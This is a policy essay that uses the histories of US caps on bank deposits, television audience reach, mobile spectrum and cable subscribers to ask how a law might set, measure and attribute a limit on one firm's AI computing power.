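# Ownership Caps in Banking, Broadcasting and Spectrum as Models for Limits on One Firm's AI Compute

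## The three caps and the idea of limiting one firm's AI compute

An ownership cap is a limit, fixed in advance, on how much of a resource or market one owner may hold. To apply it, a regulator measures the holding and compares it with the limit, without having to prove that the owner has done harm or is about to. The United States has put such caps on bank deposits, television stations and the radio spectrum that mobile phones use. A law limiting how much AI computing power one firm may own or control would also be an ownership cap, so people drafting or judging one could learn from the long records of the other three.

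### How a cap differs from antitrust law

Under antitrust law, an agency or a court defines a market, identifies who competes in it, and decides whether a particular deal or practice would weaken that competition. For bank mergers, the test in the U.S. Code is whether the effect in any section of the country may be "substantially to lessen competition". A merger of two banks with branches in the same small city can fail that test even if together they hold a tiny fraction of the nation's deposits.

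Checking a cap only requires dividing a firm's holdings by the total. When NationsBank and BankAmerica agreed to merge in 1998, the trade paper American Banker, in *Anti-Bigness Sentiment Keeps Deposit-Share Caps Alive*, put the combined bank at 8.1% of the country's deposits. The national limit was 10%, so the cap did not block the merger, regardless of how it might affect customers in a given town. Congress had provided that the deposit cap did not change the antitrust laws, so a large interstate bank merger also has to pass antitrust review.

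In *Treasury Under Secretary for Domestic Finance John D. Hawke, Jr. Testimony*, Hawke gave Congress the clearest explanation of why to have a national cap as well as antitrust review. Courts and agencies judged bank mergers almost entirely by their effects on local markets, and a merger between banks in distant states changes very little in any local market. From 1980 to 1997, the three largest banks in a metropolitan area held on average between 65% and 68% of its deposits, while the ten largest banking organisations nationwide went from about 19% of national deposits to 30%. Antitrust reviewers had no grounds to object to most of that national growth, which a national cap does cover.

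Critics of caps call them crude. Stuart Stock, a lawyer for several of the biggest banks, told American Banker that caps may stop deals that make economic sense and let through deals that hurt competition. Logically, he was right on both counts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and radio spectrum, made the same argument against its television cap in its draft repeal order, *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026). It preferred to review each transaction on its own facts rather than apply a single measure that may have little to do with the deal.

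But the crudeness has advantages. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002), the order that ended the spectrum cap, still credited the cap with making acquisitions simple to review and giving the market certainty. Before spending anything on lawyers, a firm could work out whether the cap allowed a purchase.

### The three caps

The deposit cap comes from the US *Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994*, which let banks expand across state lines. The Federal Reserve Board may not approve an interstate purchase by a bank holding company (a company that owns banks) if the buyer would then control more than 10% of all deposits in insured US institutions. Federal regulators apply the same limit when banks themselves merge across state lines. The limit has an exception for purchases of failing banks. A second limit of 30% covers deposits within a single state,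 and states can change it. When American Banker surveyed the states, Iowa's limit was 10% and New Mexico's was 40%, while Michigan and Utah had none.

The national television cap is much older. The Communications Act of 1934 contains no ownership limit, and the FCC created one in 1941 under its general power to regulate in the public interest. The cap at first limited the number of stations one owner could have. Since 1985 it has also limited national audience reach, and since 1996 it has limited only reach. Reach is the share of US television households living in the markets where an owner has a station, whether or not they watch it. Congress set the latest level, 39%, in 2004. The FCC (2026) adopted a repeal on 6 August 2026, but it takes effect only on 11 January 2027, so the cap is still law in early December. Butts (2026), in *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV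 Ownership Rule*, reported that a coalition of unions and nonprofits has asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to suspend the repeal. Jacobson (2026), in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*, described parallel challenges by two pay-television trade groups in the D.C. Circuit.

The FCC wrote the spectrum cap in 1994, as it prepared to license new mobile services. In any one area, no company could hold more than 45 MHz of the spectrum licensed for three kinds of mobile service. Megahertz measure the width of the band a company may use, and a wider band can carry more traffic. The commission loosened the cap for rural areas in 1999 and later for the whole country, then let it lapse in favour of case-by-case review.

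| Cap | First level | Later levels | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits, national share | 10% (1994) | None | In force |
| Television, national | 3 stations (1941) | 5 stations (1944); 7 (1954); 12 (1984); 12 stations and 25% reach (1985); 35% reach, no station limit (1996); 45% (FCC decision, 2003); 39% (Congress, 2004) | In force; repeal due to take effect 11 January 2027; court challenges pending |
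| Mobile spectrum, per area | 45 MHz (1994) | 55 MHz in rural areas (1999); 55 MHz everywhere (2002) | Ended 1 January 2003 |

The television limit changed seven times in 63 years. The deposit limit has not changed in 32.

### Two aims that come apart

People defend ownership caps for two reasons. One is to protect competition, because customers pay more or get worse service when one firm controls too much of a resource. The other is to keep economic or political power in many hands, even where prices are fine and customers are happy. Both reasons often support the same cap, but they can lead to different answers about whether it is still needed. A healthy market is a good argument for dropping a cap meant to protect competition, but it is almost irrelevant to a cap meant to disperse power.

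The spectrum cap was a competition rule. In 1994 the FCC worried that a company with enough spectrum could shut out efficient rivals, cut the quantity or quality of service, or raise prices. It also wanted to avoid an excessive concentration of licences and spread them among many kinds of applicant, but it tied those goals to competition as well. That left the cap open to repeal or change under another provision of communications law, which required the commission to review its telecommunications rules every two years and repeal or modify any that competition had made unnecessary. By late 2001 the FCC found real competition among mobile carriers, which removed the main stated reason for the cap.

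The deposit cap was meant mainly to disperse power. Roger Ferguson, then a Federal Reserve governor, told American Banker that deposit caps had no economic rationale and had more to do with "perceptions of concentration of power". Kenneth Guenther of the Independent Bankers Association of America, which represented small banks, said, "Political power follows economic power." Medley's history of the act, *Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994*, traced earlier barriers to interstate branching, including a 1927 law, partly to concern about concentrated finance. *Market Share Caps*, from ILSR, a group that campaigns for local ownership, described the 10% limit as an addition to the bill meant to calm public fear of a few banks growing too large and powerful.

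Economists have criticized the cap for this ever since. Brookings' *It's Time to Let Banks (Even Big Ones) Compete* (2006) called for replacing it with ordinary merger standards because, it argued, the national limit has no rationale in antitrust law or economics. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a rule meant to disperse power does not need an antitrust rationale. It does need some account of how much power is too much, and the 10% figure alone doesn't give one. Bankers who liked caps were also thinking about competition. Terry Jorde, who ran a $25 million bank in Cando, North Dakota, valued her state's own 25% cap for the fairly standard reason that a large bank can afford to lose money for longer than a small rival can.

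The television cap has had several aims, and their importance has changed over time. The FCC's declared goals are competition, diversity of viewpoints and localism, meaning programmes that suit the local community. Diversity of viewpoints applies the aim of dispersal to opinion. By 1984 the commission had concluded that neither diversity nor competition required the cap, and in 2003 it kept a cap for localism alone. It reasoned that a network that owned stations nearly everywhere would hardly need affiliates, the local stations that carry its programmes but belong to someone else. The affiliates would then lose the bargaining power to choose programmes for their own towns. In 2026 the FCC found that this argument no longer held because streaming lets a network reach viewers without a station. The coalition in the Ninth Circuit relies on the older aims of ensuring a diversity of perspectives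 and preventing dominance by conglomerates.

### Why anyone thinks compute can be limited

Compute here means the computing power used to train and run AI models. The word can refer either to an amount of work, counted in operations (single arithmetic steps), or to capacity, which is the number of chips a firm has and how many operations per second they can perform.

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues made the standard case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Developers have found that performance improves predictably as they train models with more compute, and by the paper's figures, the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Data and algorithms matter too, but restricting access to them is much harder. Four properties make compute easier to regulate. It is detectable, because large-scale development takes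 thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a supplier can decline to deliver. It is quantifiable in operations per second. Its supply chain is also narrow, with a few companies, often just one, dominating the key steps.

An ownership cap would use all four. The regulator must be able to find a firm's holdings, measure them in a single unit and stop the next delivery, and a narrow supply chain leaves it only a few sellers to watch. The older caps were still easier to introduce, because the regulator already controlled the step that each cap restricted. Broadcast and spectrum licences exist only because the FCC grants them, and banks need federal approval to merge. AI chips are goods that firms buy, rent out and resell, so a compute cap would need a checkpoint of its own.

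Heim and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, so a fixed number of chips can produce more capable models each year. Some powerful models also need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. Their answer to the first problem is that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as extra compute keeps improving models. This is a fairly good defense of a cap on firms if the aim is dispersal, which depends on how far one firm is ahead of the rest, but a poor one if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach.

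They also warned that control over compute is a form of power, which regulators and governments can abuse, as companies can. An agency that decides who may have more chips would hold a good deal of that power.

### Limits on a firm, a training run and a facility

A per-entity compute cap limits the total AI computing power that one firm may own or control, however the firm uses it. A training threshold, such as the 10^26 operations that Heim and colleagues gave as an example, applies only to the computation used in a single training run.

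A limit on the size of a training run does not cap a firm's total compute. Suppose a firm has 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power, and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach a threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The firm could train a dozen models a year, each just under the threshold, without breaching the limit. It could also use the chips to serve customers or run its own research agents, neither of which involves a large training run. A limit on the size of one data centre would also leave total compute uncapped, since a firm can build several.

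A cap can be a share of some total, like the 10% of deposits, or an absolute amount, like 45 MHz or twelve stations. Under a share cap, the permitted amount grows with the total. An absolute cap on compute would be easier to check, because the regulator would need to know only how much one firm has. For a share cap, it would also need a decent estimate of everyone else's chips.

Percentages can also mislead. Each deposit sits in one bank, so if no bank held more than 10% of deposits, there would have to be at least ten banks. Audience reach can overlap. A household in Chicago counts towards every owner with a station there, so any number of owners could each reach 39% of the country. Chips are more like deposits, except that when one firm owns a chip and another rents it, the chip could count towards both.

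### What a drafter has to decide

In all three cases, much of the cap's effect came from decisions other than the choice of number. A cap also needs rules for what counts and towards whose total. The television rule counts only half the households in a market when the owner's station there is on the UHF band, so a 39% cap can allow a reach of 78%. From 1999, the spectrum rule ignored stakes of up to 40% held by passive institutional investors. Rules like this one, which decide whose total a partly owned, managed or leased asset counts towards, are called attribution rules.

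The deposit cap limits only growth through acquisitions, so a bank may pass 10% by attracting new deposits. A compute law with the same wording would let a firm buy as many chips as it could pay for, provided it did not buy another firm.

The drafter also has to say how the limit will keep up with a total that grows quickly. Heim and colleagues expected compute thresholds to go out of date fast and wanted reviews built in from the start. The text must state who may change the number or let a firm exceed it. Congress put the 10% deposit limit in statute. The FCC both created and ended the spectrum cap by its own rules. For television, Congress told the FCC to write 39% into the FCC's rules, and the two sides now in court disagree about whether the commission may still remove it.

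## Setting the number

Almost none of the limits in the three histories came from a calculation. Congress took the 10% deposit limit from a proposal that had failed three years earlier. The television limit went through eight levels, and the reasons for them mostly explain why the limit rose but not why it stopped where it did. The FCC did the arithmetic for its 45 MHz spectrum limit two years after adopting it. A fourth American cap, on one company's share of cable television subscribers, was based on a formula, but challenges to it succeeded in court twice.

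### Banking: a cheap concession

Robert Litan, who wrote the Brookings essay against the deposit cap, traced the cap's limits of 10% nationally and 30% within a state to 1991. The Senate passed them that year as part of a banking bill, but the House did not accept them. Both limits returned in the 1994 interstate banking bill as a concession to people who feared giant banks.

The concession required little of the banks at the time. BankAmerica, the largest, held 3.7% of national deposits in June 1994, and NationsBank came second with 2.7%. No bank had to sell anything, and BankAmerica could nearly triple its share before reaching the limit.

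Litan looked for a reason behind the 10% national limit and found almost none. In 1991 a Senate committee had written that it did not want large banks to acquire "undue financial power", without explaining how much was undue. So he tried the usual antitrust measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the antitrust agencies of the time called a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Five banks with 20% each score 2,000, so Litan put the lowest share worth worrying about at roughly 20%, twice the national limit. He could have argued for a higher share, since a bank with only tiny rivals would need about 42% of deposits to reach 1,800 on its own. The 30% state limit is easier to justify by this measure, because three banks at that limit would score 2,700. Litan was willing to keep the state limits if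 Congress repealed just the national one.

He also considered whether the number made sense as protection against bank failures that could drag down the financial system. It does not, because regulators had already rescued the uninsured depositors of banks with $35–40 billion in deposits, or about $100 billion in 2006 money, and 10% of national deposits was by then about $600 billion. A cap meant to keep every bank small enough to fail without a rescue would have had to be somewhere under 2%. Litan thought the danger had receded anyway, but in 2008 Washington Mutual collapsed and Wachovia had to find a buyer. Both were on his list of the ten largest deposit holders, with 3.1% and 4.8% of deposits in 2005, so a 10% limit would not have stopped them reaching a dangerous size.

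That leaves political power, where Litan's argument is weaker. He pointed out that big companies often fight each other in Washington. Securities and insurance firms kept the large banks from entering their businesses for nearly two decades. He also said that groups made up of many small members, such as the National Rifle Association and the teachers' unions, can have more influence than any one bank. Both observations seem right, but the existence of other routes to influence doesn't show that size confers none. Big firms can also check each other only if there are several of them, and preserving that is part of what a cap does.

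White (2005), in *Riegle-Neal's 10% Nationwide Deposit Cap*, had already called the national limit arbitrary and unnecessary. An arbitrary limit may still be needed, as with a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, where nothing happens at 66 that doesn't happen at 64. Antitrust law already protected competition, but no law other than the cap stopped a few people from controlling too much of the country's money.

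Kenneth Guenther, the small banks' lobbyist, told American Banker that letting a few magnates control more than 10% of deposits would give them too much power. Jim Leach, who chaired the House Banking Committee, said that caps kept small banks around for customers who disliked big ones, and he opposed raising the national limit. Neither explained why the limit should be 10% rather than 8% or 15%. The states, free to choose their own limits, did not agree on a number either. According to Litan's table for the end of 2005, their limits ran from 13% in Missouri to 50% in Alaska, and four states had none. The case for 10% is that some limit was better than none, and that Congress set it before any bank had a reason to fight it.

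### Television: eight levels and few derivations

The FCC's draft repeal order recounts the history of the television ownership limit. In 1941 the FCC allowed one owner three stations and declared that any greater concentration would be against the public interest. In 1944 it raised the limit to five, and the order gives no separate reason for that figure. In 1954 it raised the limit to seven, provided that at least two were UHF stations. The two extra stations were meant to encourage investment in UHF and had little to do with how much ownership was too much.

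By 1984 the FCC thought it could repeal its station limit without harm, but feared that immediate repeal would cause a disruptive restructuring of the industry. It therefore set a temporary limit of twelve stations, to expire after six years. A year later it became more cautious. It made the limit of twelve permanent and barred any group from reaching more than 25% of households, so that a group could not simply buy stations in the twelve biggest cities. This is a good reason for having a reach limit as well as a station limit, but it would support 20% or 30% equally well.

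In 1996, Congress ordered the FCC to raise the cap to 35% and abolish the limit on the number of stations. The FCC's history records the instruction but no reason for the figure. The FCC later decided to keep the 35% cap, but the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back because the agency had not shown that the cap advanced any of its goals.

The FCC had two reasons for setting the television cap at 45% of households in 2003. It wanted networks to gain economies of scale by owning more stations, so that they could compete with cable and satellite. It also wanted to keep a network's own stations from reaching more of the country than its affiliates combined. This second reason comes closer than anything else in the television record to deriving a number. If a network's own stations are in markets with 45% of households, its affiliates serve the other 55%. But the same reasoning would support any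 limit under 50%.

Congress cut the figure to 39% in 2004, while a legal challenge to the 45% was still pending. An often-repeated story is that Viacom, which owned CBS, and News Corporation, which owned Fox, had already gone past 35%, and that Congress set the cap to fit their holdings so they wouldn't have to sell stations. The FCC neither confirms this nor mentions the two companies in its history of the rule. The amendment itself only replaced "35 percent" with "39 percent", without giving a reason. The story is plausible and would explain why the figure isn't round, but it should count as unconfirmed.

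### Spectrum: counting the rivals

The FCC had an advantage in capping spectrum because the total amount is fixed. A limit on each company's holdings therefore also sets a minimum number of companies.

The commission set its cap without that calculation, or at least without publishing one. In 1994 it described 45 MHz as a "minimally intrusive" way to keep the market competitive. In 1995 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, said that a narrower FCC limit on existing cellular companies lacked economic support. *Broadband Personal Communications Services* (1996), the FCC order that answered the court, dropped the narrower limit and kept the 45 MHz one. By then, the commission's staff had calculated HHI scores for several possible mobile market structures and concluded that the 45 MHz cap was needed to prevent undue concentration.

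The figure was also practical. Each of the two existing cellular companies in an area already had 25 MHz, so a 45 MHz cap let each add 20 MHz, or two of the smaller new licences. Many companies told the FCC that this was enough to launch digital services. The FCC said in the full text of the same order that it expected at most five or six competitors in an area.

The FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1999) sets out the arithmetic most clearly. The cap was 45 MHz, about a quarter of the roughly 180 MHz available for the mobile services it covered, so at least four companies would be needed to use all the spectrum. Four equal carriers would have 25% each, so the HHI could not exceed 2,500.

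Some companies wanted a higher limit. A group of rural carriers suggested 90 MHz, which the FCC refused because two companies could then hold all the spectrum, as they had when each area had two cellular carriers. It refused 70 MHz because that could leave only three companies. At 55 MHz there would still have to be a fourth carrier, but three companies could take 165 MHz and leave it just 15. The table uses the same arithmetic to show the most concentrated outcome each limit would allow.

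| Cap | Most concentrated split of 180 MHz | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 45 MHz | 45, 45, 45, 45 | 2,500 |
| 50 MHz | 50, 50, 50, 30 | 2,593 |
| 55 MHz | 55, 55, 55, 15 | 2,870 |
| 70 MHz | 70, 70, 40 | 3,519 |
| 90 MHz | 90, 90 | 5,000 |

The FCC's claim about four carriers is correct. The method distinguishes four carriers from two quite clearly, but it barely distinguishes 45 MHz from 50 MHz. It gives a drafter a range, and the drafter needs another basis for choosing a number within it.

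The FCC's limit guaranteed only four carriers. Even with four of equal size, the concentration index would be 2,500, well above the 1,800 at which the antitrust agencies called a market highly concentrated. The FCC cited a model by the economist Reinhard Selten in which a cartel is certain with up to four competitors, has a 22% chance with five, and has about a 1% chance or less with six. The commission did not endorse the model as fully applicable to mobile phones, and used it only to warn against letting the number of carriers fall. But if the model did apply, the FCC's own limit was too loose, because it allowed a market of four. To guarantee six carriers, the cap would have had to be below 36 MHz, since five carriers with 36 MHz each could hold all 180 MHz.

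The price evidence was more useful because it was about what customers gain from one more rival. Economists working for Bell Atlantic, a carrier that wanted the cap gone, found that prices fell a lot when a third company entered a market and barely fell further with the fourth and fifth. But the Yankee Group, a research firm, found that in New York the price per minute dropped 18% after the first new company joined the two cellular carriers, then another 30% after the second. The FCC sided with the Yankee Group, and added that a fourth or fifth company may bring better service or new features even if prices stay the same. Prices were falling generally in those years, so the New York figures probably overstate the new entrants' effect.

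In rural areas the commission doubted that many carriers could survive whatever the cap, so it allowed 55 MHz there in the same order.

### Cable: the one cap with a formula

In 1992 Congress told the FCC to limit how many subscribers one cable company could serve. Congress worried that a company with enough subscribers could make a new channel fail by refusing to carry it. The FCC set the limit at 30% in 1993 and in 1999 justified it with a calculation, which the D.C. Circuit set out in *Time Warner Entertainment Co., L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001).

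The FCC estimated that a new channel needed 15 million subscribers to cover its costs. That was 18.56% of the roughly 80 million households with cable or satellite service, which the FCC rounded up to 20%. It assumed that a channel reaches only half the subscribers of the companies that agree to carry it, because some cable systems lack room or carry other programming instead. To reach 20% of the market, the channel therefore needs access to companies serving 40%, which the FCC called the open field. If the two largest companies each have 30% of the market and both refuse to carry the channel, 40% remains open and the channel just survives. If they each had 40%, only 20% would remain open and the channel would fail.

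As a formula:

cap = (100% − m ÷ p) ÷ k

Here m is the market share the newcomer needs, p is the fraction it reaches where it gets carriage, and k is the number of large companies that refuse to carry it. If m is 20%, p is 50% and k is 2, the cap is 30%.

The court rejected the FCC's choice of two for k. Judge Williams accepted that the FCC could prevent any single company from being able to put a channel out of business by refusing to carry it. But if only one company refuses, a 40% open field supports a cap of 60%. To justify a 30% cap, the FCC had to show either that two companies might collude or that Congress had authorised it to guard against two companies independently rejecting the same channel. The court found that the FCC had no evidence that companies might collude. The FCC had made the general argument that collusion is less likely with more firms, but that would justify lowering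 any cap. The judges also concluded that Congress had not authorised the FCC to guard against independent refusals. Congress had told it to prevent companies from *unfairly* blocking channels, and the judges did not consider it unfair to decline a channel on its merits. The court did not decide whether 40% was the right open field.

The FCC tried again in 2008. It accepted that only one company would refuse, gathered new data for the other inputs, and arrived at 30% once more. The D.C. Circuit's *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009) gives the details.

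| Input | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a channel needs | 15 million | 19.03 million |
| All subscribers | about 80 million | about 96 million |
| Share needed (m) | 18.56%, rounded to 20% | about 20% |
| Fraction reached where carried (p) | 50% | 27.42% |
| Open field needed | 40% | 70% |
| Companies that refuse (k) | 2 | 1 |
| Cap | 30% | 30% |

Of the three figures that the FCC measured again, only p changed enough to matter. The new calculation gave the same 30% cap as before, but it would have given about 60% if the FCC had kept its old assumption that p was one half. The commission attributed the change in p to cable companies now putting most new channels on digital tiers with fewer viewers. The court found the change a little surprising, since cable systems had far more room for channels than in 1999. Judge Ginsburg greeted the unchanged cap with a sarcastic *mirabile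 dictu* (Latin for "wonderful to relate").

The FCC lost this time because it had not accounted for competition from satellite companies. They had grown to serve about a third of all subscribers, and almost half of their customers had switched from cable. A cable company that refused a popular new channel risked losing viewers to satellite, and the channel was more likely to survive the refusal. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit had told the FCC to take account of this. The commission replied that measuring the effect would be "quite difficult", and its data on whether channels survived stopped in 2001. The court struck down the cap as arbitrary and capricious, the ordinary ground for rejecting an agency rule that lacks a reasoned basis.

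The judges in 2001 had used a stricter test because cable companies choose what to show and so have free-speech rights, but the 2009 court did not need that test. An agency that set a compute cap with the same gaps could therefore lose under ordinary administrative law, even without a free-speech claim.

I think the formula exposed weak assumptions that a bare number would have hidden, so the record doesn't show that formulas are a mistake.

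 Congress never had to state the assumptions behind 10%, so no court could take them apart.

### What each method would need for compute

These records show three ways to set a cap: by political bargain, by a minimum number of rivals, or by a survival threshold like the one for cable channels. Any of them could produce a per-entity compute cap, but they require quite different evidence.

Setting the limit by political bargain requires the least information. Legislators would want to know how much compute each large firm has today, so they can predict who would object. The 10% deposit limit passed when the largest bank was under 4%. If the leading AI firm already held more than the proposed figure, there would be pressure to raise the figure until it fitted, as allegedly happened with Viacom and the 39% broadcast cap. The weakness of a bargained limit is that when the industry changes, nobody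 can test whether it still serves its purpose, because nobody wrote the purpose down.

The minimum number of rivals comes from the same division as for deposits or spectrum, so a cap of 25% of all compute means at least four holders. The drafter would then need evidence, like the New York phone prices, on how a fourth or fifth well-supplied AI developer affects prices, quality or choice. The drafter would also need to know how much compute a firm needs to compete at all. If training and serving a leading model took 15% of the total, a 10% cap would mean at least ten holders, but none would have enough compute to do it.

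It also matters whether a firm's share of compute is a good guide to its position in the market. In mobile phones, spectrum share was a poor guide. The two original cellular licences in each area covered 50 of the 180 MHz, yet by the FCC's figures cellular carriers had about 86% of the country's mobile subscribers at the end of 1998. The total amount of spectrum is also fixed, whereas chipmakers can produce more chips, so one firm's large holding of compute shuts out others only while supply is short.

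For a survival threshold, the newcomer would be an AI developer that has to rent its compute, and the danger would be that the largest owners refuse to rent to it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the developer needs 2% of all compute and can rent a tenth of any willing owner's capacity. Willing owners must then hold an open field of 20% of all compute, so the cap on each owner is 80% if one refuses and 40% if two do. If the developer can rent only a twenty-fifth of a willing owner's capacity, the open field rises to 50%, and the caps fall to 50% and 25%.

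The inputs are so uncertain that the formula could justify almost any cap, and a court would notice. The drafter would need data on how much compute recent entrants started with, how much of the large owners' capacity is for rent, and whether any owner has refused to rent to a rival. Using a k of 2 would require evidence of collusion. The drafter would also have to consider the newcomer's other options, such as buying its own chips, because the FCC lost in court in 2009 for neglecting the equivalent options. The 2% figure would soon be out of date, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

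### Deriving a number for political power

None of the three methods can establish from data alone how much compute gives one firm too much political power. There is no equivalent of the 15 million subscribers a channel needs to survive. Litan's complaint about "undue financial power" would apply equally to undue computing power.

A legislature can supply the missing premise itself, though, and then calculate the cap from it. The 2003 television limit included a simple premise of this kind, that no network should reach more of the country than everyone else in its system combined. For compute, the equivalent is that no firm may hold more than all the others together, which gives a cap of 50%. If no two firms together should hold more than half, the cap is 25%, and if no five should, it is 10%. The deposit limit, had it covered all growth, would have kept any five banks from holding more than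 half of deposits, although nobody seems to have defended it that way.

The cable litigation offers some support for this approach. Judge Williams held that the government's interest in a diversity of voices justified guaranteeing a channel at least two routes to its audience, even without a threat to competition. The D.C. Circuit could then derive a number from that premise and the 40% open field, which it took as given. A compute law could likewise start from something that must stay possible even if the largest owner turns hostile, such as a university or public agency getting enough compute to check that owner's claims about its models.

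In the cable case, however, the number that followed was 60%. Protecting people against one hostile owner leads to a loose cap, because it only requires that enough compute remains elsewhere. Anyone who wants a limit near 10% has to argue that several large owners might act together, or that they would have too much influence even if they didn't. The judges in the cable case wanted evidence for the first claim. The second is a judgement about how a democracy should work, which a legislature is better placed to make than an agency.

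## Deciding what to count and who counts as one owner

Which firms a cap restricts depends not only on the number a legislature picks but also on how the law defines the measure and the owner. The measure is what the regulator adds up and the total it compares that sum with. The definition of an owner determines which firm an asset counts toward when one firm finances it, another runs it and a third uses it. In television, one counting rule gave station owners more room to expand than all the increases in the reach limit since 1985 combined.

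### Audience reach

The FCC works out an owner's national audience reach by simple division:

reach = television households in the owner's markets ÷ all US television households

Nielsen, the audience-research company, supplies both figures. It divides the country into 210 markets by assigning each county to the city whose stations its residents watch most. An owner with two stations in Atlanta counts Atlanta's households once.

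Broadcasters have long objected that reach does not measure viewing. In comments that the FCC cited in its draft repeal order, the National Association of Broadcasters pointed out that in any given minute of 2024, even in prime time, fewer than one in ten Americans were watching a broadcast station. Sinclair, one of the largest station owners, called it a mistake to treat a company at the cap as if it had 39% of the national audience. The FCC agreed that reach may indicate little about a company's bargaining power or finances.

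This is a sound criticism of reach as a measure of market power, since a station that hardly anyone watches adds as much to its owner's total as the market leader would. But the FCC also wanted to limit how many homes one owner could speak to, and reach measures this directly. Reach is also easy to check, because the FCC needs only a list of stations and Nielsen's household counts. Under a cap on actual viewing, an owner's total would change with its ratings, and a popular program could put it over the limit.

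The same company can look small or huge depending on the measure. In March 2026 the FCC waived the cap so that Nexstar, the largest station owner, could buy its rival Tegna. The agency stressed in *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026) that Nexstar would own less than 15% of full-power stations, or 259 of 1,777. The two companies put their combined reach at 54.5%. Both figures can be right because a station in New York reaches far more homes than one in rural Texas, and because different owners' reaches overlap.

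### The UHF discount

Even the 54.5% figure understated the share of homes reached, because it applied the 50% discount for stations on the UHF (ultra high frequency) band.

This discount had a good technical reason when the FCC adopted it in 1985. Analog UHF signals weakened faster with distance than signals on the older VHF (very high frequency) band, so a UHF station covered a smaller area, and roughly 60% of households then got television only through an aerial. Counting everyone in a UHF station's market would have overstated its audience, so the FCC counted half of them. About 41% of commercial stations were on UHF that year, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Media Ownership Rules* (Scherer, 2021).

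The effect on the cap is easy to calculate. Let u be the fraction of an owner's households that it reaches by UHF. Each of those counts as half a household, so the owner's counted reach is its actual reach × (1 − u ÷ 2). An owner whose counted reach is exactly 39% therefore has:

actual reach = 39% ÷ (1 − u ÷ 2)

| Share of the owner's households reached by UHF (u) | Largest actual reach under a 39% cap |
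|---|---|
| 0% | 39% |
| 25% | 44.6% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 75% | 62.4% |
| 100% | 78% |

Nielsen counted 121 million television households in 2021. At that count, an owner with only VHF stations could reach 47 million homes, while one with only UHF stations could reach 94 million.

The technical reason for the discount disappeared on 12 June 2009, when full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting. Digital signals work well on UHF, but on VHF they suffer interference from household electrical devices and require larger aerials, so the discount now favoured the better channels. More than 200 stations moved to UHF, and by the end of the year 73% of commercial stations were on it.

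The FCC had predicted in 1998 that digital television would make the UHF discount unnecessary, and in 2003 it adopted a plan to phase it out for stations owned by the four big networks. Congress reset the cap at 39% a few months later without mentioning the discount, and the FCC postponed the question. It did not propose abolishing the discount until September 2013, and it voted to do so in August 2016. Its summary of the decision in the Federal Register (2016) described the cap as "effectively 78 percent" for a group with only UHF stations. The FCC let groups keep stations that put them over the limit only if they had owned or applied for them by the day of the 2013 proposal, so owners had nothing to gain from rushing to buy stations while it deliberated.

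Eight months after the vote, the FCC restored the discount under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, who had voted against abolishing it. In its 2017 order, the FCC did not dispute that the discount had lost its technical basis. It argued that abolishing the discount had sharply tightened the cap for some owners, and that the earlier commission had never asked whether a tighter cap was justified. It concluded that it had to review the cap and the counting rule together.

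This argument has some merit. An owner with 60% actual reach, all of it UHF, counted as 30% under the old rule and was well within the cap, but would have been far over it without the discount. However, the switch to digital television had loosened the cap just as much in 2009, and the FCC did not ask then whether a looser cap was justified. If a change in the counting rule calls for a review of the cap, so does a change in technology that doubles what the rule allows.

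Public-interest groups sued, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case without ruling on the substance. In *Free Press v. Federal Communications Commission* (2018), the court found that the groups had not shown that the decision would injure any of their members. They had pointed to a merger between Sinclair and Tribune that only the discount made possible, but had not offered evidence in time that even one member watched television in an affected market. A similar gap in evidence could keep outsiders from defending a compute cap in court, though the law creating the cap could specify who may sue.

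The FCC had restored the discount "for the time being", pending a review of the whole rule. That review ended more than nine years later with the vote to repeal the cap. In its draft of the repeal, the FCC argued that abolishing the limit would be no radical change, since owners could already reach 78% of the country. They could reach that much only because of the discount, which nobody defended on technical grounds.

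A drafter who needs a technical adjustment can write an expiration date for it into the law. Congress set the deadline for the switch to digital television by statute, and could have made the UHF discount expire on the same day.

### The size of the total

A share cap also depends on the total, and a firm close to the limit has reason to want a larger total. By early 2007 Bank of America held about $584 billion in domestic deposits, around 9% of the national total. It could acquire about $64 billion more before reaching the cap, far too little to buy any of its four largest rivals. American Banker's *B of A Said to Lack Allies for a Higher Deposit Cap* described a three-page paper that the bank was circulating in Washington. The paper suggested adding credit union deposits and money market mutual funds to the total, while leaving the 10% cap unchanged. These funds invest in short-term debt,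 and many savers use them much like bank accounts.

| What the total includes | 10% ceiling | Room to buy | Bank of America's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits counted under the law | $648 billion | $64 billion | 9.0% |
| Plus credit unions | $707 billion | $123 billion | 8.3% |
| Plus money market funds | $883 billion | $299 billion | 6.6% |
| Plus both | $942 billion | $358 billion | 6.2% |

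With both additions, the bank could have bought any American bank except JPMorgan Chase or Wachovia.

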